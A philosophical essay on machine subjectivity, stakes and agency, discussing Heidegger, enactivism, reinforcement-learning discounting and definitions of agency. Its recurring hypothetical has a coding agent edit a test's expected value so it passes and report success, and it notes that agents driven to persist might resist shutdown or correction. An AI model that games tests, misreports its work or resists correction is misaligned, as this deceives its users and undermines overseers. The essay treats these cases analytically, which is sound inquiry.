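Some researchers hope to make progress by modelling the structure of subjectivity. *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents* (2026) defines subjectivity as the structured manner in which a world is given to a subject, and argues that any attempt to formalise it computationally must take account of the structures that phenomenologists describe. *Body-Grounded Perspective Formation and Conative Attunement in Artificial Agents* (2026) describes two attempts by a researcher named Pae to do this. In the first, an artificial agent had an internal variable that changed slowly and separately from its choice of actions. When its surroundings switched between two regimes, the variable's response depended on the direction of the switch, so the agent's present state partly reflected its past. In the second,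 the variable also influenced perception, and the agent encoded the same observation differently depending on its history.

This has some merit. A carpenter who has spent the morning on warped boards will be suspicious of the next one, and Pae's agent has a simple version of that. The newer paper adds signals from the agent's own body and argues that if we treat sensing one's body as a relation of information, a non-biological system could in principle be a subject.

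But the measurements show only that the structure is there. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 also has a state that depends on its past, since at 19 degrees the heating may be on or off depending on whether the temperature has been rising or falling. Nobody takes this as a sign that the thermostat has a point of view. To conclude that there is a subject who has experiences, we would also need to show that the right structure is sufficient for experience, and the argument for that would have to come from outside phenomenology. The studies are good evidence for the more modest claim that an agent's past can shape what it responds to.

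In his lectures, Heidegger describes an experiment that should caution anyone looking for such structure. Researchers photographed the image on the retina of a glow-worm facing a window. The picture showed the window frame, a large letter R stuck to the pane, and the faint outline of a church tower. Heidegger says we can't infer from this what the glow-worm sees, because we don't know how the animal uses the image in seeing. Likewise, finding information about a hammer in a robot's network doesn't show how the robot uses that information or what, if anything, it sees. Changing the information and watching the robot's arm would answer the question about use, but not the one about seeing.

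The functional reading keeps the most testable claims and lets us compare people, monkeys, robots and language models in the same terms. It gives up the first-person description, including the felt pull towards action that Dreyfus accused Agre of leaving out. I think this loss is only partial, though Masís would call it total. Heidegger observed that a missing hammer makes us notice the whole workshop. He reached this by reflecting on experience, but it also suggests something to look for in systems whose experience we know nothing about. Functional readers should admit that anything they find this way is a fact about organisation, and that phenomenology suggested the idea but did not prove it.

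They also avoid the consequence about agency, since they can describe a coding agent as acting without deciding whether it has experiences. They still have to explain where its chain of purposes ends. If they say it ends in the goal of moving the accounts, they lose Heidegger's distinction between a goal and a for-the-sake-of-which. They might do better to point out that developers train a model to be a helpful assistant in every conversation, a role that no single task completes and that shapes how the model goes about all of them. But a carpenter can face the question of whether to go on being a carpenter, and a steady way of working doesn't show that the model faces any such question.

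## Can anything be at stake for a machine?

If the bookkeeper reports the wrong total for March, her firm may pay its suppliers too little and she may lose her job. The language model that gave her the total is then used for another conversation. Many critics of machine agency care more about this difference than about whether machines have experiences. They argue that a chain of purposes has to end in a being with something to lose, and that a machine has nothing to lose.

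### Death and metabolism

One version of the argument comes from what Heidegger calls being-toward-death. He means that a person lives with a possibility that is certain, that could come at any time, and that nobody else can take over, rather than the moment when the body stops working. Shakeri reads this as the source of care, the structure by which things matter to Dasein. A carpenter's time is limited and every job uses up some of it, so it matters which jobs she accepts.

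Heidegger thought that animals come to an end without living toward death, so he would not have thought that a robot lives toward death just because its battery could run out for good.

Enactive biology has a less demanding standard, by which even a bacterium has something at stake. The school grew out of the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's work on systems that produce themselves, and it owes much to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who started from metabolism. EBSCO's *Mortality and Morality by Hans Jonas* explains that the matter in a living thing is only its temporary content. Unlike a stone, which persists without doing anything, an organism has to keep replacing its own material. Jonas concluded that every living thing, even a plant, has a concern for its own being.

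The philosopher Evan Thompson illustrates the idea with bacteria that swim toward sugar. The sugar would be the same molecule without bacteria, but it is food only because something needs it to stay alive. *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005) argues that self-production alone doesn't explain this, because a system either produces itself or doesn't, and that doesn't account for doing better or worse. The paper adds adaptivity, an organism's ability to regulate itself in relation to the limits within which it can survive. A bacterium with this ability can be in trouble, and do something about it, well before it dies.

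Enactivists call a system precarious if it would fall apart without its own continuing activity. *The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) distinguishes systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, and illustrates each with a glider, a small pattern that moves across the grid in the Game of Life, a computer simulation. A collision with another pattern can destroy a glider, but hardly anyone would say that this is bad for the glider, so fragility is not enough for something to be at stake. A bacterium is a better candidate for having something at stake because it acts to stay within the limits of what it can survive.

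### Does a reinforcement learning agent have endless lives?

Shakeri applies the argument from death to reinforcement learning. An agent of this kind usually tries to maximise a discounted total of its rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Shakeri says that engineers use γ to keep this infinite sum finite, "not to model mortality". Because the agent starts again when an episode ends, it has in effect infinite lives, and Shakeri concludes that it calculates without stakes.

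We can test the formal part of this claim. If an agent values later rewards as much as earlier ones but survives each step only with probability γ, its chance of surviving to collect the reward at step t is γᵗ. Its expected total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the same sum as for an agent that always survives but discounts rewards by γ per step. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at every step, the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 for both agents.

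This equivalence is well known. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) derives it from a constant hazard rate λ, with γ = e^(−λ), and interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) extends it to hazards that change over time.

| | Discounts by 0.99 and never dies | Doesn't discount, and has a 1% chance of dying at each step |
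|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 100 | 100 |
| Actual total | Always 100 | 10 or less for about one agent in ten, and more than 230 for another one in ten |
| Length of life | Endless | 100 steps on average |

An agent that maximises its expected total has no reason to behave differently in these two situations. The formula therefore doesn't show that the agent has endless lives, because it also describes an agent that will probably be dead within 70 steps. It doesn't matter that the engineer chose γ to make the sum converge, since the mortal agent's sum converges because the agent dies.

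The equivalence does little to show that anything can be at stake for a machine. If a mortal agent and an immortal one would do exactly the same things, this kind of mortality is no evidence that anything matters to either. The agent can neither foresee nor avoid its death, whereas a bacterium can do something about most of the dangers it faces.

Shakeri makes a better argument, that people fear a cliff because they can die, whereas the value that a reinforcement learning agent assigns to a situation is an arbitrary number. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that, for an agent that maximises reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state that it can never leave and where the reward is always 0. If the agent's world contains a cliff, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and each step alive gives a reward of 1, then staying alive has a value of 100 and going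 over the cliff has a value of 0, so the agent keeps away from the edge.

If we subtract 2 from every reward the living agent gets, staying alive is worth −100 and death is still worth 0, so the agent jumps off the cliff. In a world without death, the subtraction would not change its behaviour, because every option would lose the same 200 points.

An engineer can thus turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it by changing one number, and the program runs equally well either way. A bacterium that swam away from its food would soon die. This difference doesn't depend on how long the agent lives or why anyone chose γ.

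### Deaths that somebody can undo

An agent in training may fall off a simulated cliff thousands of times and learn from each fall, because its network survives. By contrast, *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a theoretical agent whose interaction with the world never ends, and which cannot learn from its past about being switched off for good. If someone switches it off and on again, there is only a gap in its experience.

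Liu (2026), in *Time Without Death*, argues that people learn about death from the deaths of others, and that a machine could do the same. A child learns at a grandparent's funeral what people do when someone dies, and the lesson matters to her because she will die too. Liu thinks that a machine could learn all this without it mattering to the machine, if someone outside can copy the machine or restore it from a backup. For decades, engineers have simulated creatures that die, but whoever runs the simulation can undo the deaths.

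Liu tested part of this with simple reinforcement learning agents. An observer watched other agents die and leave something useful to the survivors, then could make a sacrifice to provide for its own successor. Some observers were exempt from loss because their skills would be copied forward. Both groups learned the pattern equally well, scoring about 0.9, but the exempt observers made the sacrifice at a rate of about 0.05, compared with about 0.95 for the others.

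The result is clear, but it doesn't quite support Liu's conclusion. By Liu's own test, none of these observers faced a death that nobody could undo, since Liu could have stopped the program and restored any of them. Their behaviour changed even though the loss was final only under the rules of the simulation. Liu concedes that the experiments measure behaviour, and that no such experiment could settle whether human death is different in kind or just something nobody happens to be able to save us from.

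It is also doubtful that things matter only to those who will die. Suppose doctors learned to restore anyone from a backup. Death would be much less frightening, but toothache would still hurt, and a carpenter could still quarrel with her brother. Liu cites the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought a deathless life would become barren. Even if he was right, a barren life would be bad for the person living it, so something would still be at stake for her.

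This supports Di Paolo's emphasis on doing better or worse, and counts against resting the whole argument on death. An enactivist could argue that toothache exists only because bodies can fail. That may explain how pain arose, but it doesn't show that pain would stop mattering to someone whose body could always be repaired.

### From a vulnerable body to care for others

If machines lack stakes because they lack vulnerable bodies, engineers could try to give them such bodies. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this within reinforcement learning and argue that it would make machines more adaptable and caring.

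They borrow two conditions from Heidegger and define them formally. An agent has being-in-the-world if its sensors, its motors and its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) are part of the state of its environment, so that events there can change them. In an ordinary simulation, a robot's camera works equally well however often the robot hits a wall, but in the kind of environment they propose, a collision could blur the robot's vision or weaken an arm.

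The paper defines an agent as mortal if it can enter states from which it can't continue and can't be reset. Its integrity is its ability to avoid those states, and its health is the likelihood that it will keep that ability over a given period. The paper describes "being-towards-death" as a mnemonic for this property, not a metaphysical claim. That is the right way to use the term, because the definition describes a body that can break down, whereas Heidegger was describing how a person lives with the certainty of dying.

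The agent's drive to keep going is a drive for empowerment, a measure of how much its actions influence what happens next. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent could reach in a given number of steps. An agent that can reach eight states has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, while a dead agent can reach only one and so has log₂ 1 = 0. An agent that tries to keep its empowerment high will therefore avoid death even if nobody rewards it for surviving. Subtracting 2 from its rewards wouldn't make it jump off the cliff, because it isn't adding up rewards, though an engineer could still program it to minimise empowerment.

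Christov-Moore and colleagues base the step to caring about others on two further claims. The first is that other agents can expand or restrict what an agent can do, so over a long life it has a reason to keep useful partners in good condition. The second is that an agent in an uncertain world has no fixed boundary. Such an agent treats whatever it can reliably predict and coordinate with as part of itself, and this could come to include a dependable partner.

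The paper reports no new experiments, and the ones it cites are less encouraging than its argument. In one simulation, an agent gave up some of its freedom of action so that a pet could move around more, but the researchers had included the pet's states among those whose variety the agent was maximising. In another, two agents each had to keep their bodies in balance to survive. An agent helped its partner only when its own drive included the partner's need, and not when it could merely observe the partner's condition.

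In both cases, then, researchers had built in the concern for others. Shared vulnerability may still have helped, but it wasn't enough on its own. The argument from useful partners also fails where care matters most. The paper begins with settings such as eldercare, where the person who needs help may have little to offer the robot in return.

Christov-Moore and colleagues leave several questions to future work, including how agents with different kinds of bodies would treat one another and whether concern for others would survive competition. They also admit that an agent with a drive to persist might resist being shut down or corrected, but suggest that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be even more dangerous. They don't test this either.

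### A slow internal state and a simulated body

Pae's experiments approach mattering from another direction, by giving an artificial agent a past that affects how its world appears to it.

The agent in *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents* moves around a grid with three zones that differ only in how noisy its observations are. It gets no reward and learns by predicting what it will observe next. It has a slowly changing internal variable, g, made up of twelve numbers. The training signal that improves its choice of actions can't alter g.

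After training, the agent spent nearly all its time in the quietest zone. Pae then swapped the noisiest and quietest zones every 40 steps. A score computed from g rose gradually after a swap in one direction and fell after a swap back, with a different time course. Pae calls this dependence on the past "hysteresis". The randomness of the agent's choices differed little between the two directions. These results are medians over five training runs. They are modest, because a running average of recent noise would also rise after one swap and fall after the other, so only the difference in time course suggests anything more than such an average.

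In *Same World, Differently Given*, Pae (2026) measured how much g changed the agent's encoding of its observations. Over 30 runs, the encodings' main direction of variation rotated by a median of 25.5 degrees compared with an agent whose g was set to zero. Amplifying every signal equally couldn't have produced this rotation. The evidence that a temporary disturbance left a lasting trace was weaker. After the disturbance, g became less open to revision than in undisturbed runs, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.075). The agent's behaviour hardly changed, partly because Pae had frozen the part of the network that chooses actions.

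The agent in *Body-Grounded Perspective Formation and Conative Attunement in Artificial Agents* also has a simulated body, represented by a number for how well it is doing. The number tends to rise near the top of the grid and fall near the bottom, and the agent senses it only roughly. To test whether the body's history affects g, Pae lowered the number for 20 steps and measured how far g had moved after the shock ended. The median shift was 0.25 in the full model and 0.04 when information about the body couldn't reach g.

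The most telling result is that all the agents learned to predict which moves would be good for the body, but they acted on those predictions much less unless Pae added a training term that pushed their choices toward those moves. With the term, they spent a median of 69% of their time in the corner that was best for both body and prediction. Without it, they spent 38.4% of their time there and entered the zone that was bad for the body far more often.

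A low body signal also has no further consequences in Pae's equations, such as dulling the agent's senses, slowing it down or ending its life. Pae doesn't claim that the agent is conscious, and describes the measured quantities as computational analogues of perspective. The experiments support that description. They show how a bodily past could influence what an agent perceives, but not that anything the agent perceives is good or bad for it.

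### Language model agents that can run out of power

Several enactivist writers have recently written about language models. In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) argue that an artificial system takes part in language as an agent only if it has a body whose condition carries over from one encounter to the next, its exchanges change both partners, and it has a future it can lose. A chatbot without memory meets none of these conditions, and an assistant that remembers its user meets only the second.

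Chen and Chen list six existing systems that meet all three. In one, DECIDE-SIM, four language model agents share a location where they can negotiate, threaten and transfer power to one another. Each agent loses power every turn and shuts down permanently if it reaches zero. Chen and Chen also built an agent that learns which ways of speaking make a partner more willing to protect it. When they reset its body, the agent's words still influenced the partner but no longer affected how long the agent could keep going.

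In these systems, what an agent says can decide whether it survives. But it isn't obvious what dies when an agent in DECIDE-SIM runs out of power. The network that wrote its pleas is unharmed and could generate another character's words, just as a novelist can write a drowning sailor's cries for help without being in danger.

A defender could answer that the agent is the character, with its memories and its power level, and not the network, since a person is more than her neurons. This is a reasonable way to count agents, and it implies that the character really does end. But the character's wish to survive is as easy to reverse as the reward in the cliff example. With different instructions, the same network would play a character that willingly gave its power away and shut down.

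*OpenLife* (2026) defines life-like autonomy as acting in ways that contribute to one's own continued existence. Suppose a language model agent earned the money to pay for the computers it ran on, and stopped when the money ran out. Enactivists would disagree with each other about whether this agent had stakes of its own. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) explains that the strict version of enactivism ties autonomy to metabolism, while softer versions accept artificial forms of self-maintenance. *A Matter of Time* (2026) asks whether a system regenerates its own organisation, whether that organisation is precarious, and whether the system's norms are tied to its continued existence. The agent is precarious, but it buys its upkeep from a data centre and doesn't regenerate anything itself.

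### Borrowed purposes

Perhaps a machine doesn't need stakes of its own. When a language model totals the March invoices, the bookkeeper and her suppliers have a lot at stake, and the model's chain of purposes could end with them. Critics reply that a hammer's chain of purposes also ends in somebody else's life, and that this is what makes it equipment.

The critics are right that borrowed stakes don't give the model any of its own. If the bookkeeper closes the window halfway through, she still has to deal with the invoices, but the model has nothing left to finish. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026), an enactivist paper, makes the related argument that language models lack true linguistic agency, so the person has to do more to sustain a conversation.

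But a thing can serve someone else's purposes and still be more than equipment. The bookkeeper works for her firm's purposes, and a guide dog takes its owner to an office it has no interest in. Both also have needs that would remain if the job disappeared. The critics therefore have to show that the model has no needs or purposes of its own.

A defender can answer that training also gives a language model the lasting role of a helpful assistant. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) separates the question of whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from the question of whether its standards of success come from itself. Rafiee and Sutton think that reinforcement learning agents do evaluate their own behaviour, but by a standard that someone else has set. They deny that language models can evaluate their own outputs without outside signals, but models now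 routinely find mistakes in their own drafts. It is harder to say whether a language model's standards of success come from itself.

A standard can be a system's own even if it came from outside, just as a role can on Haugeland's account. The hunger of Freeman's rabbit, for example, came from evolution but still belongs to the rabbit.

Shakeri considers a version of this objection, that a zebra's brain also minimises a quantity, prediction error, and answers that the zebra does so as part of a life it can lose, whereas nothing is at stake for the AI system beyond the quantity it minimises. This rightly moves the question from where a standard came from to what happens to a system that falls short of it. A rabbit that ignores its hunger starves, but an inaccurate model keeps running until its developers retrain it, and they could also retrain an accurate model to be inaccurate without damaging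 it.

The comparison with evolution also shows that a system's training objective needn't be what is at stake for it. Natural selection favours rabbits that leave many descendants, but it produced animals with other needs, so a rabbit that can't breed still has a great deal to lose. Training could in principle also produce a system whose needs differ from its objective. To find out whether it had, we would have to examine the system itself rather than the reward used to train it.

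Rafiee and Sutton ask what an artificial agent would have to maintain to maintain itself, and suggest its battery, its hardware or its learned competence. Competence is the most interesting of these for a theory of tool use. If a robot carpenter's skill faded without practice, and careless work wore out the arm it needed for practice, its mistakes would leave it unable to continue doing carpentry, as a human carpenter's might. Its owners could still restore the skill from a backup and replace the arm. If they didn't, we would know what the robot had lost but still need a reason to think that the loss mattered to the robot and not only to its owners.

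## Can a system be an agent without being a subject?

We may never know whether losing its skill would matter to a robot carpenter. Several theories of agency avoid this problem by leaving out experience and defining an agent by what it does, how it learned to do it, or how it maintains itself. Language models count as agents under some of these definitions but not others.

Suppose a programmer is writing the part of an accounting program that adds 20% tax to an invoice. A test runs the program on an invoice for £100 and checks that the answer is £120. The program returns £100, so the test fails. The programmer tells a coding agent to make the tests pass. The agent opens the test file, changes the expected answer from £120 to £100, runs the test again and reports that everything passes.

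### Predicting the next move

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. *Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) explains them with everyday examples. From the physical stance, we work out a thermostat's behaviour from its circuit and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we only need to know that it is meant to keep a room warm. From the intentional stance, we attribute beliefs and desires. If we know that Krisztina likes Handel, we can predict that she will buy a ticket when the opera house stages *Orlando*, without knowing anything about her brain.

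Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, treat the intentional stance as a useful strategy that implies nothing about what the system really is. Wong reads Dennett as making the stronger claim that a system is an agent if we need the intentional stance to make sense of its behaviour. Neither reading requires the system to experience anything.

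The design stance explains the edited test poorly. Developers built the coding agent to write working programs, so we would expect it to correct the tax calculation. The edit makes sense if we say instead that the agent wants the tests to pass. But it is easy to find a desire that fits after the event, so the attribution should also help us predict what the agent will do. If the programmer locks the test file, an agent that wants the tests to pass should look for another way, such as making the program return £120 whenever the invoice is for £100. If it does that, we have a good reason to talk about what it wants.

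### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe completely, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

"Discovering Agents" uses as its main example a mouse on the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way three times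 out of four, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the ice will go left in order to end up on the right. This change in behavior shows that the mouse was going right to get the cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on whenever the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the trained policy, because it stops changing when training ends.

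A coding agent can still qualify as an agent, although its weights are usually frozen too. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people usually adapt when somebody tells them that their actions will have different consequences, and we can tell a coding agent the same kind of thing. Suppose the programmer adds that the original tests will be restored before the final check, so editing them will achieve nothing. A script that always copies the program's answer into the test file would carry on as before, but a coding agent that corrects the tax calculation instead has adapted without any change to its weights. Current models can often do this, and a programmer could check a particular one in an afternoon.

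### Learning from consequences

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) looks at how a system came to behave as it does. It starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that an action comes from an internal state the system has learned to use as a sign of something in its surroundings. A bird that has learned to peck at red pellets meets this condition, but so does AlexNet, a neural network that learned to label pictures and doesn't seem to pursue anything.

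Butlin's explanation is that AlexNet can't learn to do one thing for the sake of another. Its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, what the system does now affects what it can do later, and the learning method takes account of this. One such method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

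R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, γ makes later rewards count for less, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. Suppose a system gets a reward of 1 when the tests pass, γ is 0.9, and the system has already learned that changing the expected answer is worth 1. It now opens the test file, an action that earns no reward and has an estimated value of 0. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the estimate for opening the file rises. The system learns to open the file because of what it can do there. Developers of language models generally use other algorithms, but these can also reinforce an early step because of a later result.

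In 2022, Butlin concluded that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because during training their outputs never affect their later inputs. But systems trained by reinforcement learning still count as agents after their training ends. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train coding agents on tasks with many steps, in which opening a file changes what the model reads next, so these systems are agents by Butlin's criterion.

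Oddly, this criterion would exclude a second model trained purely to imitate records of the first. The imitator might edit the same test in the same way, but Butlin wouldn't count it as an agent, because nothing in its training was sensitive to the consequences of its outputs. Kenton and colleagues would count it as an agent if it responded to the news about the restored tests. Their definition is more useful to a programmer deciding what to guard against, since both models would do the same damage.

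Butlin has another reason to care about history. Natural selection favoured hearts that pumped blood, which is why a heart that doesn't pump is failing. Butlin argues that learning can likewise give a whole system a goal, and so a standard by which it succeeds or fails. If developers rewarded a coding agent only for passing tests, then editing the test was a success by the standard its training gave it, and a failure only by the programmer's standard.

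Some philosophers think agency requires more than a history of reward. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that we may reasonably describe systems as acting for reasons if they use a model of their environment to search through possible futures. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency by the ability to model counterfactual outcomes of one's actions, and allows that artificial systems may have it. A coding agent would meet this condition if it worked out beforehand that the test would pass with £100 instead of £120, and made the edit for that reason.

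### Systems that make themselves

The best-known enactive definition is harder to satisfy. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) require an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings (individuality), be an active source of its interaction with them (interactional asymmetry), and regulate that interaction by its own norms (normativity). They test these conditions on simple cases.

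A gas in a container isn't an individual, because only the container holds it together. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth is good for the kitten by the kitten's own norms, but the cat is the one acting. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of a tremor, but the tremor doesn't serve any norm of theirs. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It produces its own membrane and powers its own movement, and its swimming helps keep it alive. The definition doesn't mention experience or restrict agency to living things.

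Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, because otherwise an observer has to do it. A clock, for example, counts as one thing because people use it to tell the time. If every agent needed an observer to pick it out, each observer would need another observer, without end. This argument shows that some agents must distinguish themselves, but not that all must, so a machine whose boundary depends on its users could still be a dependent kind of agent.

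In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the conditions to language models and conclude that they are not autonomous agents. A model isn't the product of its own activity or even affected by it, it doesn't generate its own norms, and it is only partly the source of its interactions. They reach the same conclusion about models with added tools, memory and planning, which engineers call agents. They compare the basic model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to know what he is doing. They call a language model a "library-that-talks", which can carry out tasks with a purposeful structure but has no purposes.

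The point about being the source of an interaction is the weakest of these when we apply it to the coding agent. The programmer starts the job, but the agent then chooses which files to open and what to change. The 2009 paper requires only that an agent sometimes alter the terms of its interaction. Its example is a diver, who is an agent because she leapt, even though gravity causes her fall. The point about individuality is much stronger, because the edit changes the test file and the log but leaves the network unchanged. The point about norms depends on the enactive arguments about stakes.

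Someone who accepts all three conditions will deny that the coding agent is an agent, but they will still need a way to distinguish it from the script that copies answers into the test file. The word Barandiaran and Almendros prefer, "automaton", applies to both.

### Does it depend on where we draw the line?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent depends on how we choose to describe it. They start from a version of the enactive conditions, divided into four: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting to pursue it. They argue that we have to make a choice about each condition before we can say whether a system meets it. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

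The boundary between an agent and its surroundings can depend on the activity. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr that closely resembles Merleau-Ponty's cane, a stick in a person's hand may belong with the person or with the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Goals are even easier to assign than boundaries. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Ruling out such goals requires a further principle about which goals are meaningful.

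This explains the disagreement about frozen weights. If any new response to new information counts as adapting, the coding agent adapts when it reads that its edits won't last, but not if adapting requires a change in the weights. It also matters what we count as part of the system. The network alone only produces text, while the network and the harness together edit files. If we also include the programmer, the instruction to make the tests pass comes from inside the system.

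Abel and colleagues go too far in calling these choices arbitrary, since they also suggest that we might choose frames by how well each one predicts or explains. Saying that a rock wants to roll downhill adds nothing to what we know from gravity, but saying that the coding agent wants the tests to pass helps us predict what it may do when somebody locks the file.

An enactivist can also reject the first step of Abel and colleagues' argument. Abel and colleagues require only that an agent have a boundary, while Barandiaran and colleagues require that it establish its own. A bacterium builds its membrane regardless of the frame a biologist uses to describe it. The argument about boundaries is therefore stronger for machines than for organisms, a result many enactivists would welcome.

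### Looking inside

According to Wong, researchers who study agency mostly take one of two approaches. Some look for the right internal organisation, while others look for behaviour that makes sense only as the behaviour of an agent. Wong thinks neither approach is enough. Starting from the organisation of known agents, such as a central nervous system or a metabolism, may exclude systems that act in an unfamiliar way, while going by behaviour makes it too easy to count a system as an agent. Wong argues that if we discovered that nothing inside a system could support agency, we would stop calling it an agent, however much it behaved like one.

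Wong asks whether ChatGPT is more like a personal assistant or a hammer, and leaves the question open. One reason to doubt that it is like an assistant was that language models did poorly on puzzles that test abstract reasoning. Models have since become much better at these, so that reason is now much weaker. Another was that we don't understand how the models' organisation produces their abilities. That remains largely true, but it is only a reason to withhold judgment.

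Wong also points out that asking whether a system can act at all is different from asking whether a particular behaviour is an action. A kick is an action, but a knee jerking under a doctor's hammer isn't. We can make a similar distinction for the coding agent. If its connection fails and leaves the test file half written, that is something that happened to it, while changing £120 to £100 looks like something it did. But in Wong's view, asking which behaviours are actions already assumes that the system is an agent, so being able to make this distinction doesn't prove that it is one.

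Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose criteria that combine the two approaches. An agent's actions must be grounded in beliefs and desires, they must make sense given its model of the world, and we must be able to trace what caused them. To check this for the coding agent, researchers could use the method proposed for the simulated arm and its stick. They would alter whatever in the network represents the test's result and see whether the agent then edits the code differently.

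### Why people see intentions in chatbots

People attribute intentions on very little evidence. Freire and colleagues describe a classic experiment by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which people watched triangles and circles move around and saw a story of pursuit, fear and escape. One explanation, from the psychologist Justin Barrett, is that mistaking a bush for a predator did our ancestors less harm than failing to recognize a real one.

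Language makes the tendency stronger. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by simple pattern matching, and many users felt that it understood them. Freire and colleagues call this response to fluent text "linguistic pareidolia", after the term for seeing faces in clouds. They add that grammar may contribute, since "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" has the program as its grammatical subject, where we expect a speaker.

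De Santis and Rizzi (2025), in *Noosemia*, think that not knowing how a system works also matters. Someone who gets a surprisingly apt answer is like an audience member at a magic show who knows there is a trick but is still amazed. This is plausible, but they support it with argument and personal experience rather than measurements. If they are right, engineers who understand a model well should attribute fewer intentions to it, which somebody could test.

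Freire and colleagues cite research in which many people credited language models with some degree of consciousness, and heavier users did so more. Use might encourage the belief, or people who already hold it might use the models more. Yun and colleagues found that people treated the chatbot Day as a social partner while remaining aware that it was artificial, and some felt guilty after teasing it. In their study of values, 13 of the 20 participants came away convinced that AI can understand human values, but participants distinguished understanding values from having them. People can therefore say that a chatbot "wants" something without believing that it has a mind.

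How people attribute agency to AI systems doesn't show whether the systems have intentions. *Rethinking personhood and agency* studies these attributions without trying to settle whether AI has agency. People felt that ELIZA meant what it wrote, even though it had no intentions. The same feeling about a current chatbot therefore can't be good evidence that it has intentions, though this doesn't show that it lacks them.

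Freire and colleagues find no strong evidence that language models have intentions in the full sense. They suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people set its objectives and limits. The term fits the coding agent fairly well. But the case for saying that the agent has a goal depends on what it does when someone locks the file, not on how it talks, so a system that never wrote to its user could pass the same test.

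### What were the tests for?

We can use theories that define agency by goals to describe the coding agent as trying to make the tests pass, but it is harder to use them to explain why editing the test was the wrong way to do it. To explain that, we need to know that the test is there to find mistakes in the program, that the program has to calculate the right tax, and that the firm has to send its customers correct invoices. Similarly, a carpenter who needs a two-metre board could repaint the marks on her tape measure until the board measured two metres. She would achieve that goal, but only by acting as if she no longer understood what tape measures are for.

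Barandiaran and colleagues give a table, pen, paper, computer and lamp as an example of things that form a "workplace" only because an observer finds it useful to group them. Heidegger used almost the same collection to show how equipment belongs together through the work people do with it. The two points are compatible. The desk and its contents are not an agent, but anyone who works there relies on how they fit together. A phenomenological account can describe this reliance, which a bare list of goals leaves out.

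The account also describes how a situation calls for one action and not another. To an experienced programmer, the failing test points to the tax calculation, and she goes there without considering whether to change the test. The coding agent responded to the same test as something in its way. In the style of Agre's hyphenated roles, the programmer is dealing with the-test-that-shows-me-the-fault, and the agent was dealing with the-test-I-have-to-get-past. This difference suggests that engineers could tell the agent what the tests are for, or train it on jobs where a wrong calculation causes trouble several steps later, even after every test has passed.

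Without a subject, however, the account can't include the pull that the programmer feels towards the calculation, or a way of living that the agent's own purposes could ultimately serve. Those purposes ultimately serve the people at the firm, and Dennett, Kenton and Butlin could all accept a description of the agent that went no further.

### One edit, four descriptions

People who hear about the edited test may describe it in quite different ways, and each leads them to expect and do different things.

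| The coding agent is... | What to expect | How to repair it | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| faulty equipment | The same mistake in the same conditions, even when it gains nothing | Lock the test files or use a better tool | The developer for a defect, the programmer for careless use |
| an agent with a goal | If the test file is locked, another way to get a pass | Change the instruction or the training so that success depends on the tax being right | The agent caused the edit, but the people who set its goal answer for it |
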